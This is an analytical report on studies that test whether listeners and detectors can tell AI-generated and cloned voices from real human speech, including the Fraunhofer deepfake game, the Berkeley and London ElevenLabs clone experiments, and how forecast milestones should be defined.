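The nearest test with a real voice actor comes from American radio, where Crowd React Media, a research company, surveyed 1,326 weekly listeners in May and June 2026. Radio Ink's *Study*, a trade-press report on the results, describes two scripts, a station promotion for a gas card giveaway and a reminder about Mother's Day. The professional voice actor Neil Wilson read both, and the researchers also made AI versions. Half the listeners heard Wilson and half heard the AI, without knowing which. Of those who heard Wilson, 59% said the voice was human, compared with 55% of those who heard the AI.

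If the groups were equal in size and everyone answered either "human" or "AI", the hit rate was 45% and the false alarm rate 41%. The pooled d′ would then be about 0.10, with a 90% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.22, so listeners were close to guessing. The result would narrowly miss counting as "no practical difference" with an equivalence bound of 0.2, but would easily qualify with a bound of 0.5. The groups also had similar opinions of the voices. The only rated quality that differed significantly was funniness, with 33% finding the human funny and 26% the machine.

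The study is good evidence about ordinary people who hear a short advertisement once. It falls short of the 2016 wording mainly because the listeners were not experts. About 41% of those who heard a professional actor took him for a machine, and an expert should do better. Each person heard only one version, so nobody could compare the two, as an expert would want to. The study also covers only one actor and two scripts, both in the polished style of radio promotion. A longer or less predictable passage would give the machine more chances to stress the wrong word.

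Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench*, a public ranking of text-to-speech systems, comes closer on the listening task. Its listeners, whom it calls expert native speakers, hear two voices read the same line and choose the one that sounds more human. The pool includes a human reading of every line alongside the machine readings. Fakes are easier to spot in pairs, so a machine that did about as well as the human readings would have passed a harder test than the one on the radio.

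The rankings use Elo ratings, best known from chess, in which the gap between two ratings implies how often one side beats the other. The relevant figure for the milestone is how often listeners choose a system over the human. At 50%, either they cannot tell which is which or their errors cancel out. If they chose the human 60% of the time, a gap of about 70 points on the usual chess scale, their d′ would be about 0.36. A system chosen over the human 60% of the time would rank higher but still fail a strict test of indistinguishability.

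Yet a system that won exactly half its comparisons with the human would still not have met the 2016 wording. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* describes the listeners as vetted native speakers. Most people would set a higher bar for an expert on voices, such as a casting director or a sound engineer. The human in the comparison is a native speaker who records the line while checking the prompts. The lines come from recorded conversations and service calls, with the names and topics changed but the "ums" and false starts left in. Delivering another person's hesitations convincingly takes acting, and an amateur may do it badly. Listeners do not always like real hesitations either. When Askable Labs' raters criticised the hesitations in the human recordings, the human lost 70 of 98 comparisons.

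The Design Arena team also leaves out dramatised fiction, game characters and other speech that depends heavily on acting, though it plans to test these later. This is reasonable for a benchmark of everyday speech, but it removes the material on which a voice actor has the greatest advantage. Most lines are no longer than about 40 words, or 15 seconds, and service-call lines tend to be shorter.

No published experiment covered here has had expert listeners compare a machine with voice actors, so the milestone remains unsettled under Levermore's rule of public evidence. The wording does, however, allow a well-funded lab with a year to spare to record one actor for as long as it likes, build a system around that voice and submit the best of many takes. Because the radio listeners were close to guessing, such a lab could probably get a short commercial script past a typical expert today. The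 evidence is much weaker for an hour of a novel with several characters, or for the most skilled expert available.

### How to write a milestone that can be settled

Two people can agree on the general meaning of the 2016 item and still disagree about whether it has happened, largely because its wording is ambiguous. "A written passage" could mean any passage or one that suits the machine. "An expert listener" could mean the average expert or the best one, who may go on hearing differences for years after the average expert has stopped. "Can't be distinguished" doesn't specify a task, a number of trials or an equivalence bound. A loose reader could therefore count the forecast as met after a single wrong guess by one expert, while a strict reader could refuse indefinitely to count it as met.

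The same survey included a milestone about imitating a singer. The machine had to produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", with Taylor Swift as the example and "experienced listeners" as the judges. The combined forecast from 41 respondents was 10.8 years. Levermore marked this item as not met too, and the 2023 respondents gave it at least even odds by 2028. This milestone is better than the voice-actor one in that it names an artist, so the tester knows whose work to use for comparison. It is worse in that experienced listeners know the artist's catalogue and would recognise any released song. A fair test needs unreleased recordings, which only the artist or the record company can supply, and they have little reason to help.

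Zhang and colleagues changed "feasible" to "achieved and made public", which removes the need to guess what a lab could do. Levermore also concluded that questions about what has happened are easier to score than questions about what is feasible. But a capability may exist for years before anyone demonstrates it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the video game Angry Birds. Respondents had expected AI to beat the best human players early, but nobody had managed it by 2022, possibly because no large lab had put in the effort. Voice companies have more reason to improve their product than to pay a panel of casting directors for a test that might embarrass them.

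A forecaster can deal with this by specifying the test together with the milestone. *Audio Turing Test* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese text-to-speech, reports ratings from 857 native speakers recruited through crowdsourcing platforms, which shows that tests of this general kind are practical on a large scale. For the voice-actor milestone, an outside organisation might choose fifty unpublished three-minute passages. Ten working voice actors would read them in a studio, and a publicly available system would read them once, with no choice among takes. A hundred casting directors and audio producers would hear one reading at a time and label it human or machine. The milestone would be met if the whole 90% interval for their average d′ lay between −0.2 and 0.2. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for a hundred experts would extend about 0.08 either side of the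 average, which is narrow enough to give a clear answer in most cases.

Such a rule is too long for a twelve-minute survey that covers dozens of topics. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to resolve, and admitted that they could not always have all three. The survey could keep its one-sentence item and link to the full rule, for respondents who want the details and for whoever later scores the forecast. The rule should also say who will run the test, in which year, and what happens to the forecast if nobody runs it.

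## One listening game run in 2021 and 2026

Showing that people are losing the ability to detect synthetic speech requires running the same test twice, some years apart. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied cybersecurity research, has come closest to this with an online game in which players try to tell real clips from synthetic ones and compete with a detection program. In 2021, 472 people played with clips from 13 systems, and in 2025 and 2026, 1,768 people played with clips from 138. Fraunhofer AISEC (2026) reports in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)* that the new round kept the same interface and method of choosing clips to allow a direct comparison.

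Players in the 2026 round caught almost as many synthetic clips as before but rejected many more real ones. In the data release *Human Audio Deepfake Perception 2026*, Müller and Choong (2026) call this a "skepticism shift", meaning that listeners have come to distrust real voices but are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic ones. If so, listeners have kept up with several years of progress in speech synthesis, and a threshold based on human detection is still some way off. The error rates suggest instead that listeners have become worse at telling real and synthetic speech apart, but the clips changed so much between the rounds that any conclusion is shaky.

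### How the game works

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Markert and Böttinger, 2021) describes how the game works. In each round, the player hears one clip, which they can replay as often as they like, and presses "Fake!" or "Authentic!". The game then shows the correct answer and the detection program's answer. People can play any number of rounds, and each clip is equally likely to be real or fake.

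The game selects synthetic clips more often from systems that have fooled earlier players. Each system gets a weight of 1 − (accuracy ÷ 1.03), where accuracy is the share of its clips that players have caught so far. A system that players catch 95% of the time gets a weight of about 0.08, and one they catch half the time gets 0.51, so the harder system comes up between six and seven times as often. Müller and colleagues weighted the selection this way because many of the 2021 systems were poor, and playing them repeatedly would have taught the researchers little.

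The pooled hit rate therefore depends on which systems are in the game. If the pool held only those two systems, choosing between them at random would give a hit rate of 72.5%, but the game's method would give about 56%. Adding mediocre systems can raise the figure even if listeners haven't improved, and adding a few excellent ones can lower it sharply. The 2026 pool included recent commercial products as well as systems built on designs from 2017.

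### The results

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, all systems | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| 2026, all systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| 2026, flow-matching systems | 76.8% | 35.9% | 1.09 |
| 2026, Tacotron 2 and similar | 75.4% | 35.9% | 1.05 |
| 2026, VALL-E and similar | 65.9% | 35.9% | 0.77 |
| 2026, commercial systems | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.65 |

The d′ values are calculated from the pooled rates. Real clips don't belong to any system, so all types in 2026 share one false alarm rate, and their d′ values differ only because their hit rates do.

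Players caught flow-matching systems, which turn random noise into speech in a series of small steps, slightly more often than Tacotron 2, an older design. A system's age is therefore a poor guide to how well it fools people. Commercial systems fooled players most often. A listener with a d′ of 0.65 and no bias toward answering "real" or "fake" would be right about 63% of the time on single clips, which is well above guessing but well short of reliable. Because 0.65 exceeds even an equivalence bound of 0.5, these voices can't be called indistinguishable from human speech, at least for people playing a game about fakes. The commercial category averages over several companies' products, and the best of them may be harder to detect than 61.3% suggests.

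### Suspicion or weaker hearing

If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as doubting more real voices. A player with the sensitivity of 2021 and the false alarm rate of 2026 would catch about 80% of synthetic clips, but players in 2026 caught 71%. The nearly flat hit rate is what one would expect if extra suspicion had made up for weaker discrimination, so it does not show that people still hear artefacts as well as they did in 2021.

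Sensitivity (d′) fell by about a quarter, from 1.21 to 0.92. Bias moved from almost exactly 0 to about −0.10, which means players became slightly more inclined to answer "synthetic". With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias, they would have been right on 67.7% of both real and synthetic clips. By this calculation, weaker discrimination explains about 5 points of the 8.6-point fall in accuracy on real clips, and bias explains the other 3.6.

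Pooling the rates across players understates a typical player's sensitivity, but it does so in both years. Random variation is not a serious concern either, because the second round alone had 35,532 judgments.

A bigger problem is that signal detection theory measures only the distances between the two bell curves and the criterion, so it can't show which of them moved. The criterion was 0.60 above the middle of the curve for real clips in 2021 and 0.36 above it in 2026. Listeners may have lowered their criterion, but the same numbers would result if they had kept it and the real clips had moved towards it, because the real recordings in the second round sounded more like a machine. In that case the listeners need not have changed, and the synthetic speech need hardly have improved.

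### Different recordings of real people

The real clips came from different sources in the two runs. In 2021 they came from *ASVspoof 2019*, which used recordings of 107 VCTK speakers reading short texts in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. For 2026, Müller and Choong list sources including LJSpeech, *In-the-Wild* and ASVspoof 5. LJSpeech is a set of recordings by one audiobook narrator, which developers have used for many of their claims of parity with human speech. *In-the-Wild* holds clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from online videos. According to Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), the speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from a pool of more than 4,000 volunteers who recorded themselves on many kinds of devices, and the organisers ran much of it through the compression used for telephone calls and online audio.

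Compression and cheap microphones can make a real voice sound metallic, and a listener hunting for fakes may take that as a sign of synthesis. LJSpeech clips are hard to judge for a different reason. Developers have trained many systems on the narrator's voice, so players hear both real recordings and synthetic versions of her. In the first 100 rows of the released data, 10 clips are real LJSpeech recordings and 12 come from systems whose names show they were trained on LJSpeech. A player who learns from the feedback that this voice is often fake has good reason to doubt the real recordings.

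The choice of real recordings can easily matter this much. In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) tested 1,212 people in the United States on three collections of clips. Each person judged 20 clips from one collection. Three people judged each clip, and the researchers used the majority answer.

| Collection | Real clips judged correctly | Synthetic clips judged correctly |
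|---|---|---|
| WaveFake (real clips from LJSpeech) | 77% | 62% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (many speakers) | 85% | 67% |
| FakeAVCeleb (celebrities on YouTube) | 97% | 76% |

Accuracy on real clips varied by 20 points between collections, more than twice the fall between the two rounds of the game. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants who heard the LJSpeech narrator said they judged clips by the repeated voice. But the celebrity clips were the easiest to accept as real, so the celebrities in the 2026 game may have raised accuracy on real clips. The surrounding clips also affect how human a real voice seems, so these percentages may not hold for a different mix.

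The released file labels the source of every real clip, so the false alarm rate can be calculated for each source, which would help settle the matter. If players doubted the LJSpeech narrator far more often than the celebrities, a general loss of trust in human voices would be a poor explanation. In the first 100 rows, players called 3 of 10 LJSpeech clips and 2 of the 15 other real clips fake, but that sample is far too small to decide anything.

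### Too many fakes, and less practice

The 2026 game seems to have played more synthetic clips than the half it was designed to play. Accuracy was 68.7% overall, 64.1% on real clips and 71.2% on synthetic ones, so about 35% of the rounds must have used real clips. The first 100 rows of the data contain 25 real clips and 75 synthetic ones. If the two were equally likely, a sample this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Müller and Choong left out systems with fewer than ten judgments, but that removes synthetic clips and so would raise the share of real ones.

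Players who see the right answer after every clip can notice that most clips are fake, and answering "fake" when in doubt then tends to improve their score. With a d′ of 0.92 and 65% synthetic clips, the bias that maximizes a player's score is about −0.67. The actual bias was only −0.10, so the mix of clips could account for the whole shift towards suspicion, even if people regard voices outside the game just as they did before.

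Less practice may explain part of the fall in sensitivity. In 2021, Müller and colleagues found that among people who had played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the next ten, then levelled off. The same people played both sets of ten, so the rise does not come from weak players giving up. An early analysis of 200 players left out everyone with fewer than ten rounds, and those who remained averaged about 45 rounds. In the 2026 data the average is 20, and six of the first ten players listed stopped before their tenth round.

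Based on the 2021 learning curve, someone who plays six rounds would score 67% and someone who plays 20 would average 73.5%. That gap is larger than the roughly four-point fall in overall accuracy between the 2021 and 2026 runs. Players in 2026 also had less chance to learn any one system's flaws. The 2021 run used only 13 systems, so the same flaws soon recurred, while a player who hears ten synthetic clips drawn from 138 systems will rarely hear the same system twice.

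The players may have changed as well. Of the 200 players in the early analysis, 158 were in Germany, and most were young men with experience in IT. In the 2021 game, native English speakers did slightly better than others and older people did worse, while IT skills made no difference. The 2026 players were again volunteers who skewed young. Müller and Choong withheld the players' ages and languages to protect their identities, so outsiders can't correct for any change in who played.

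### The old clips and today's listeners

Playing the old clips to new people is a cleaner way to find out whether listeners have changed, and a public quiz does roughly this. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) describes the quiz, which uses 401 recordings from ASVspoof 2019, the collection behind the 2021 game. Each person hears 15 clips of three to five seconds, judges them one at a time, and learns their score only at the end. By 20 July 2026 the quiz had 1,681 scored responses, with an average of 10.48 out of 15, or 69.8%.

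Quiz-takers get no feedback during the quiz, so their average is best compared with the 67% that players of the Fraunhofer game scored in their first ten rounds. The quiz result is slightly higher, so there is no sign that people have become much worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech from 2019. The comparison is rough, however. The Fraunhofer game favoured hard systems, while the Lancaster researchers deliberately chose poor imitations for a third of their synthetic clips, which raises scores. A third of the synthetic clips, spread evenly over good and poor imitations, also have the sound quality of a telephone line, which may lower scores. Lancaster University publishes only total scores, which could hide a rise in suspicion if people now caught more fakes but also doubted more real voices.

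The average score has been stable across different groups of people. A *Guardian* article in July 2026 brought many new visitors, and the 520 people who took the quiz between February and July averaged about 10.5, almost the same as earlier participants.

Individual scores are much less informative than the average. If everyone had the same 69.8% chance of being right on each clip, luck alone would produce a variance of about 3.2 in the scores. The actual variance is 4.4, so luck would account for more than two-thirds of it. True ability differs between people by a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Someone who gets 13 out of 15 has probably been lucky, and an organisation that used such a short quiz to pick its best listeners would mostly pick lucky people.

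### Which way listeners lean

Experiments show no clear trend towards more suspicious listeners, although we would expect one if the public were steadily losing trust in voices. The single-clip results that Mai and colleagues reported in 2023 give a bias of about −0.08, close to that in the 2026 game. Their English recordings also came from LJSpeech. Mai and colleagues suspected that telling participants about deepfakes had made them more sceptical.

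Warren and colleagues deliberately avoided the word "deepfake" and asked whether each clip was "Human or Computer generated". Their participants leaned towards "human" on all three collections. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, late 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese listened to audiobook and interview clips. They also leaned towards "real", were right 59.11% of the time and did better in their own language. How experimenters present the task and which recordings they choose seem to affect suspicion at least as much as the year does.

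Sensitivity is also hard to improve. Mai and colleagues played five labelled examples of synthetic speech to half of their participants before the test, then scored everyone on a scale that gave more credit for correct answers when the listener was confident. The examples raised the average score by 3.8 points out of 100. Replaying clips and spending longer on the test did not help. Participants did no better at the end of 20 clips than at the start, and Warren and colleagues found the same. Only players who received feedback after every clip improved much, but a person deceived by a cloned voice on the telephone may not learn of the mistake until after losing money.

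In Mai and colleagues' experiment, results for English and Mandarin differed by 1.8 points, which was not significant. This suggests that the difficulty is not unique to English, although the test used only one speaker and one synthesis system per language.

Participants' explanations help show why instruction achieves so little. In Mai and colleagues' test, people mentioned pauses, intonation and pronunciation just as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. Warren and colleagues sorted more than 20,000 explanations. The tone and rhythm of the voice came up most often, and over a third gave only a general impression that the clip was "robotic" or "natural". Many people believed that computers cannot produce accents. Others wrongly took the sound of breathing as proof that the speaker was human. A fraudster can choose a system that produces breathing sounds, or add background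 laughter, which one participant treated as decisive.

People did well when they noticed sentence mistakes, odd speed or poor sound quality. Developers can fix these faults, so advice to listen for them will go out of date.

### Machine detectors

The detection program in the 2026 game was right about 94.5% of the time. If it erred equally often on real and synthetic clips, its d′ would be about 3.2, more than three times that of the players. The clips therefore contained plenty of evidence that people missed. The players who heard the three ElevenLabs clips in the first 100 rows mistook them for real speech, while the detector identified all three as synthetic.

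The detector's performance varied widely between systems. In those 100 rows, it accepted every real clip and missed seven synthetic ones, all from the Llasa, Spark-TTS and Dia families. It missed four of the seven Llasa clips and both Spark-TTS clips. Players caught three of the seven clips it missed. The numbers are small, but an attacker can choose the system that a detector handles worst, so an average over 138 systems may be a poor measure of how well the detector would handle a particular attack.

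Accuracy of 94.5% would also be less impressive on a telephone network than in a game. Suppose again that ten of every thousand calls are synthetic. A detector that is right 94.5% of the time on both real and synthetic calls would catch nine of the ten and flag 54 genuine callers, so about six of every seven alarms would be false. Wang and colleagues account for this problem in their scoring for ASVspoof 5, which assumes that 5% of clips are fake and weights accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a real speaker. Because real speakers are more common, a given error rate on real speech still counts for 1.9 times as much as the same error rate on fakes.

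A detector's high score may come from something other than the voice. The first version of Müller and colleagues' paper concluded that their detector clearly outperformed people, beating them on 12 of the 13 systems. They later found that a detector with about 95% accuracy had been relying on the silences in the recordings. Once they removed the silences, the detector did about as well as the players, and they revised their conclusion to say that detectors did not show the superhuman performance seen with images and video. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 cut the silence from the beginning and end of their test clips.

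Detectors are also weak on unfamiliar material. Mai and colleagues measured how often detectors gave a synthetic clip a higher "fake" score than a real one. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on the same voices and the same synthesis system scored 100%. Detectors trained on other collections scored 25%, far worse than guessing, because they often gave real speakers high "fake" scores. Individual people scored about 74% without having heard either speaker before. When Mai and colleagues averaged many people's answers for each clip, the figure rose to about 95%. Most listeners evidently hear some difference, but not clearly enough for any one of them to rely on it. A recording that circulates in public may reach many listeners, but a phone call usually has only one.

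Warren and colleagues compared people with detectors on the same clips. For the detectors, they used the average verdict of four that had been trained on the collection the clips came from. That verdict was right 78% of the time on ASVspoof 2021 and 74% on WaveFake, while the majority verdict of three listeners was right 76% and 70% of the time. On the celebrity clips, the listeners were right 86% of the time and the detectors 74%.

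On ASVspoof 2021, the detectors more often flagged real clips as fake (483 of 1,700, against 248 for the listeners), while the listeners more often missed synthetic clips (553 of 1,700, against 276 for the detectors). The detectors had a d′ of about 1.6 and the listeners 1.5, so they separated real from synthetic speech about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they called a clip fake. Only 6% of the clips fooled both. A bank could therefore have staff and software check each other, but it would have to decide which to believe when they disagree, and Warren and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many false warnings will start to ignore the warnings.

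Detectors and attacks have both improved since. For ASVspoof 5, the people who made the synthetic clips could test them against stand-in detectors and adjust their systems until the clips fooled those detectors. Some also added filters to confuse detection software. The organisers' baseline detectors did badly on these clips, although many of the 54 competing teams did much better. Success in such a competition may not carry over to real calls. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* that the field's datasets and research methods have produced detectors that fail in real-world use.

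## Two 2025 experiments with the same cloning product

The Fraunhofer game pooled 138 systems of very different quality, so its results are a poor guide to how well people detect clones from one good commercial product. Two research teams tested such a product, ElevenLabs' instant voice cloning, in papers published in 2025 and reached different conclusions. At the University of California, Berkeley, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners caught about three clones in five. They predicted that AI-generated voices "will soon be indistinguishable from real ones". In London, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged clones and real recordings to be human almost equally often. Queen Mary University of London announced their work in a news release titled *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human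 voices*.

The two teams worked at about the same time, so an improvement in the product is unlikely to explain why their results differ. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) posted a preprint under the same title in October 2024, the month the London team collected its data. Both results describe technology that is now at least two years old.

### Berkeley: voices recorded on webcams

The Berkeley voices belonged to 220 native English speakers in the United States, aged 18 to 75. *DeepSpeak Dataset v1.0* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024) describes how they recorded themselves on their webcams. Each read ten test sentences and a short paragraph, and ElevenLabs' software built a clone from this speech, which lasted about a minute. The speakers then read further sentences and answered open questions. The researchers had each clone say the same things as its speaker, using the scripts for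 the read sentences and speech recognition transcripts for the unscripted answers.

After hearing two real and two cloned examples, 300 people each labelled 40 clips, one at a time, as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, but the listeners did not know the proportion. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. These rates give a pooled d′ of about 0.73, close to the 0.65 for commercial systems in the Fraunhofer game. An unbiased listener with this sensitivity would be right about 64% of the time.

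About one listener in five did no better than guessing on the clones, and one in ten on the real voices. These shares partly reflect bias, so they do not measure how many listeners cannot tell the two apart.

### London: one clean sentence per voice

Lavan and colleagues cloned 40 speakers from VCTK, the collection of studio recordings that several developers had used, with about four minutes of read sentences from each. They also made 40 generic AI voices with ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool, which creates a new voice to match a chosen gender, age group and accent. For each voice, they used one sentence from the Rainbow Passage, a common text in speech research.

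Three groups of 50 people took part, all native English speakers living in the United Kingdom. The first group heard the human voices mixed with the generic ones, and the second heard the same human recordings mixed with the clones. The third group heard all three kinds together in a repeat experiment six days later.

| | Human voices judged human | AI voices judged human | Reported d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
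| Generic AI voices | 81% | 41% | 1.30 |
| Voice clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 |
| Generic AI voices, repeat | 72% | 39% | 2.93 |
| Voice clones, repeat | 72% | 70% | 0.13 |

Lavan and colleagues had expected that clones might be "hyperrealistic", with listeners judging them human more often than real people. That did not happen on average, but some clones were rated as sounding more real than the original speaker, and others far less real. Each rating rested on a single sentence, so some of this variation may reflect a good or bad take.

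Listeners in the clone experiments also tended to answer "human". Lavan and colleagues report this bias as a negative c (−0.29 and −0.65) because they count a human voice judged human as a hit, which reverses the sign.

The d′ of 2.93 reported for generic voices in the repeat does not fit the reported response rates. Listeners judged 72% of human voices and 39% of generic voices to be human, which gives a pooled d′ of about 0.86. Pooling lowers d′ a little (in the first experiment, the rates imply 1.11 and the reported average is 1.30), but it can hardly explain a threefold difference. A listener with the reported d′ and bias would have judged 83% of human voices and only 2% of generic voices to be human. The d′ is more likely to be wrong than the rates, since the 39% is close to the 41% from the first group for the same generic voices. The d′ scores for clones do fit their response rates.

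Even with the lower figure, listeners did far better on generic voices than on clones from the same company. The news release's claim that "AI voices" are indistinguishable is therefore wrong for half of the AI voices in the study. The 2016 forecast about voice actors allowed a machine to use a generic voice, but listeners in this experiment could still detect generic voices.

Listeners rated the generic voices as more trustworthy and more dominant than the human voices, even though the generic voices did not pass for human. The first group gave these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, before the researchers mentioned AI. Generic voices scored 58 for both trustworthiness and dominance, while human voices scored 54 and 40. Clones also sounded more dominant than the people they copied (49 against 44), but not significantly more trustworthy. Listeners may therefore trust a voice that they would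 correctly label as AI if asked.

### Why the two teams disagree

The teams used the same product on very different material.

| | Berkeley | London |
|---|---|---|
| Voices cloned | 220 | 40 |
| Speech used for each clone | about 1 minute, webcam | about 4 minutes, studio |
| Test clips | read sentences and unscripted answers, 0.9 to 53 seconds (average 5.4) | one read sentence |
| Breaths and background noise | left in | removed |
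| Clips with audible faults | no screening reported | generated again |
| Pooled or average d′ | 0.73 | 0.10 and 0.13 |

Unscripted speech probably explains a good part of the gap. Barrington and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their listeners' answers and found that unscripted clips and longer clips were judged more accurately. For a clip of medium length, the model implies a d′ of about 0.48 for scripted speech and 0.86 for unscripted speech. (This follows the researchers' description of the result. The label in their table, read literally, would reverse it.) The gap would be smaller if only Berkeley's scripted clips were compared with the London experiment, but a d′ of 0.48 is still well above London's 0.10.

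Longer clips also tended to be unscripted, so Barrington and colleagues ran a small follow-up to separate the effects of length and scripting. Thirty new listeners heard 25 new clips, including longer scripted ones and shorter unscripted ones. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted clips, and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. Length and scripting were still somewhat correlated, and neither was statistically significant in a model that included both. The median for scripted clips is not far from the accuracy of about 52% in the London study's first clone experiment.

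Spontaneous speech could expose a clone because people hesitate, restart sentences and change speed as they think, and a text-to-speech system has to invent all of this from a transcript. If the transcription software left out an "um", the clone could not reproduce it. Six recordings in the Berkeley study were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations.

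In the London experiment, Lavan and colleagues removed most of these signs. They filtered out background noise, cut breaths and other noises, trimmed silences, and avoided recordings with reading mistakes. They treated human and AI clips alike to avoid giving either kind an advantage. But audible breaths are evidence of a human speaker, so cleaning the real recordings may have made them harder to recognise as real.

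How much this mattered is uncertain, because listeners often misread such cues. The Berkeley listeners most often cited inflection, breathing and background noise to explain their answers. But the level of background noise had no significant effect on accuracy, and the worst-performing fifth relied on breathing as much as on inflection. The best-performing fifth more often mentioned the pace of speech, which the London processing would have changed only where it cut pauses.

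A simpler advantage for the London AI clips was that the researchers listened to each one and generated it again if they heard a fault over the speech. They argue that someone who wanted to deceive people would do the same. That is true of a recorded message, which a fraudster can check before sending, but in a live call the listener hears the first take. The Berkeley clips are therefore better evidence of what the product usually produces, and the London clips are better evidence of what a careful user can get from it.

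Familiarity with the material did little to help the London listeners catch the clones. They had rated every clip for other qualities before classifying it, so the first two groups were hearing each clip for at least the fourth time, and the third group for at least the second. They also heard the same four sentences from dozens of voices.

A third experiment suggests that clones of short read sentences are hard to detect even when a different product makes them. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played Mandarin sentences of less than three seconds to 30 native speakers, using clones made with the free program GPT-SoVITS. Listeners had a d′ of 0.27 for clones that the researchers had refined with a recording of the speaker reading a story, and 0.51 for clones without this step. About twelve minutes of labelled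 examples raised d′ for the refined clones only to 0.34, which was not a significant improvement. The training did change the listeners' bias, possibly because they learned that two-thirds of the clips were AI-generated. Their brain activity also differed between the kinds of speech after training but not before, so their brains were registering some difference that did not help them answer.

None of these experiments changed one factor at a time while keeping the voices and listeners the same. A direct test would take Berkeley's clips, clean and screen half of them, and play both halves to similar listeners. Until someone does this, unscripted speech is the best-supported explanation, but it explains less than half of the gap. Cleaning, screening, better source recordings and other differences would have to explain the rest.

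Based on their result, Barrington and colleagues advise people to keep a suspicious caller talking and ask open-ended questions. The advice is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because the clones in the study repeated what real people had said in answer to a question, and no listener talked with a clone. The advice may also fail against voice conversion, in which a human performer supplies the hesitations and timing.

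### The same recordings, judged human 81% or 62% of the time

The three London groups heard the same human recordings. Listeners judged these recordings human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic AI voices, 62% when mixed with clones, and 72% when mixed with both. They judged the clones human 58% of the time without generic voices in the mix and 70% with them. Lavan and colleagues suggest that a real voice sounds more real beside an obviously artificial one, and that people begin to doubt themselves when every voice is convincing.

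Listeners judged 61% of all clips to be human in the first experiment, 60% in the second, and 60% in the repeat, although the share of AI clips rose from half to two-thirds. It looks as if they expected a certain number of fakes and labeled about that many clips as AI. They gave many of those labels to generic voices when these were present, but when the only fakes were clones, which they could hardly pick out, they labeled clones and humans as AI almost equally often.

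Three groups are too few to establish such a rule, and Berkeley's listeners answered "real" for only about 53% of clips. But the result rules out defining the threshold as a fixed share of clones that listeners take for human. With a cutoff of two-thirds, the London clones would have failed at 58% and passed at 70%, with no change to the audio. Comparing clones with human recordings in the same test gives a much more stable measure, since the clones trailed by four points in one experiment and two in the other.

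The context effect is also another possible explanation for why players of the Fraunhofer game rejected more real recordings in 2026 than in 2021. Better fakes in the game could have caused the increase even if people's trust in voices outside the game had not changed.

To reduce the problem, Lavan and colleagues raise the possibility of including the same reference clips in every test, some plainly synthetic and some very convincing. For studies of deception, they also suggest matching the proportion of AI voices to what people hear in daily life. That would be more realistic, but if 1% of clips were fake, each listener would have to judge a thousand clips to hear ten fakes.

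### Two threshold rules, one set of data

London's clone results are a useful test for threshold rules because the repeat experiment used the same clips and the same kind of listeners, and took place on almost the same date. A good rule should produce the same result both times.

| | First clone experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average d′ | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| p-value against a d′ of 0 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
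| 90% interval for d′ | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Rule 1: not significantly above chance | met | failed |
| Rule 2: whole interval within ±0.3 | met | met |

Under the first rule, synthetic speech crossed the threshold on 8 October 2024 but no longer met it by 14 October, although the two averages were almost the same.

Even the first verdict depends on the choice of statistical test. Lavan and colleagues used a two-sided test, which looks for a d′ either above or below zero. A one-sided test would be reasonable for asking only whether listeners do better than chance, and it would halve the p-value to 0.05, the usual cut-off.

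The repeat has a similar problem. Lavan and colleagues also analysed its answers with a model that allowed for differences between individual clips as well as between listeners, and found no significant difference between how often people judged clones and humans to be human (p = 0.341). The d′ test on the same answers had found one. The d′ test shows what to expect if new listeners heard the same 40 clones, while the model also allows for a new set of clones. A claim about the product has to hold for new clones, so it needs the model's result, which is less certain because 40 voices is a small sample.

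Equivalence is better supported. Converting the model's results roughly into d′ gives 90% intervals of about −0.05 to 0.25 for the first clone experiment and −0.06 to 0.24 for the repeat. Both intervals stay within a bound of 0.3 even after allowing for the choice of clips. Berkeley's 0.73 fails both rules by a wide margin.

However, the second rule is useful only if its bound is well chosen. A d′ of 0.3 means about 56% accuracy for an unbiased listener. With a stricter bound of 0.2, the repeat fails, and the rounded figures are not precise enough to show whether the first experiment passes. Lavan and colleagues set no bound in advance, so their result can guide the choice of one for the next experiment but cannot itself count as crossing a threshold.

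Some listeners can hear a difference even when the average score is near zero. In the first clone experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.41. With 40 human and 40 cloned clips each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.28, which implies that listeners' true scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3. On that estimate, about one listener in six has a true d′ above 0.4. A listener at 0.4 would still be right only about 58% of the time, so a bank could not solve its problem by selecting the best listeners among ordinary people.

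It is fair to conclude from the London experiment that British adults in late 2024 could not usefully tell clones of strangers' voices from real recordings when they knew some clips were fake and each clip was a single clean, screened sentence read aloud. The Berkeley data show that this finding does not extend to unedited clips that include spontaneous speech.

### Does the clone sound like the right person?

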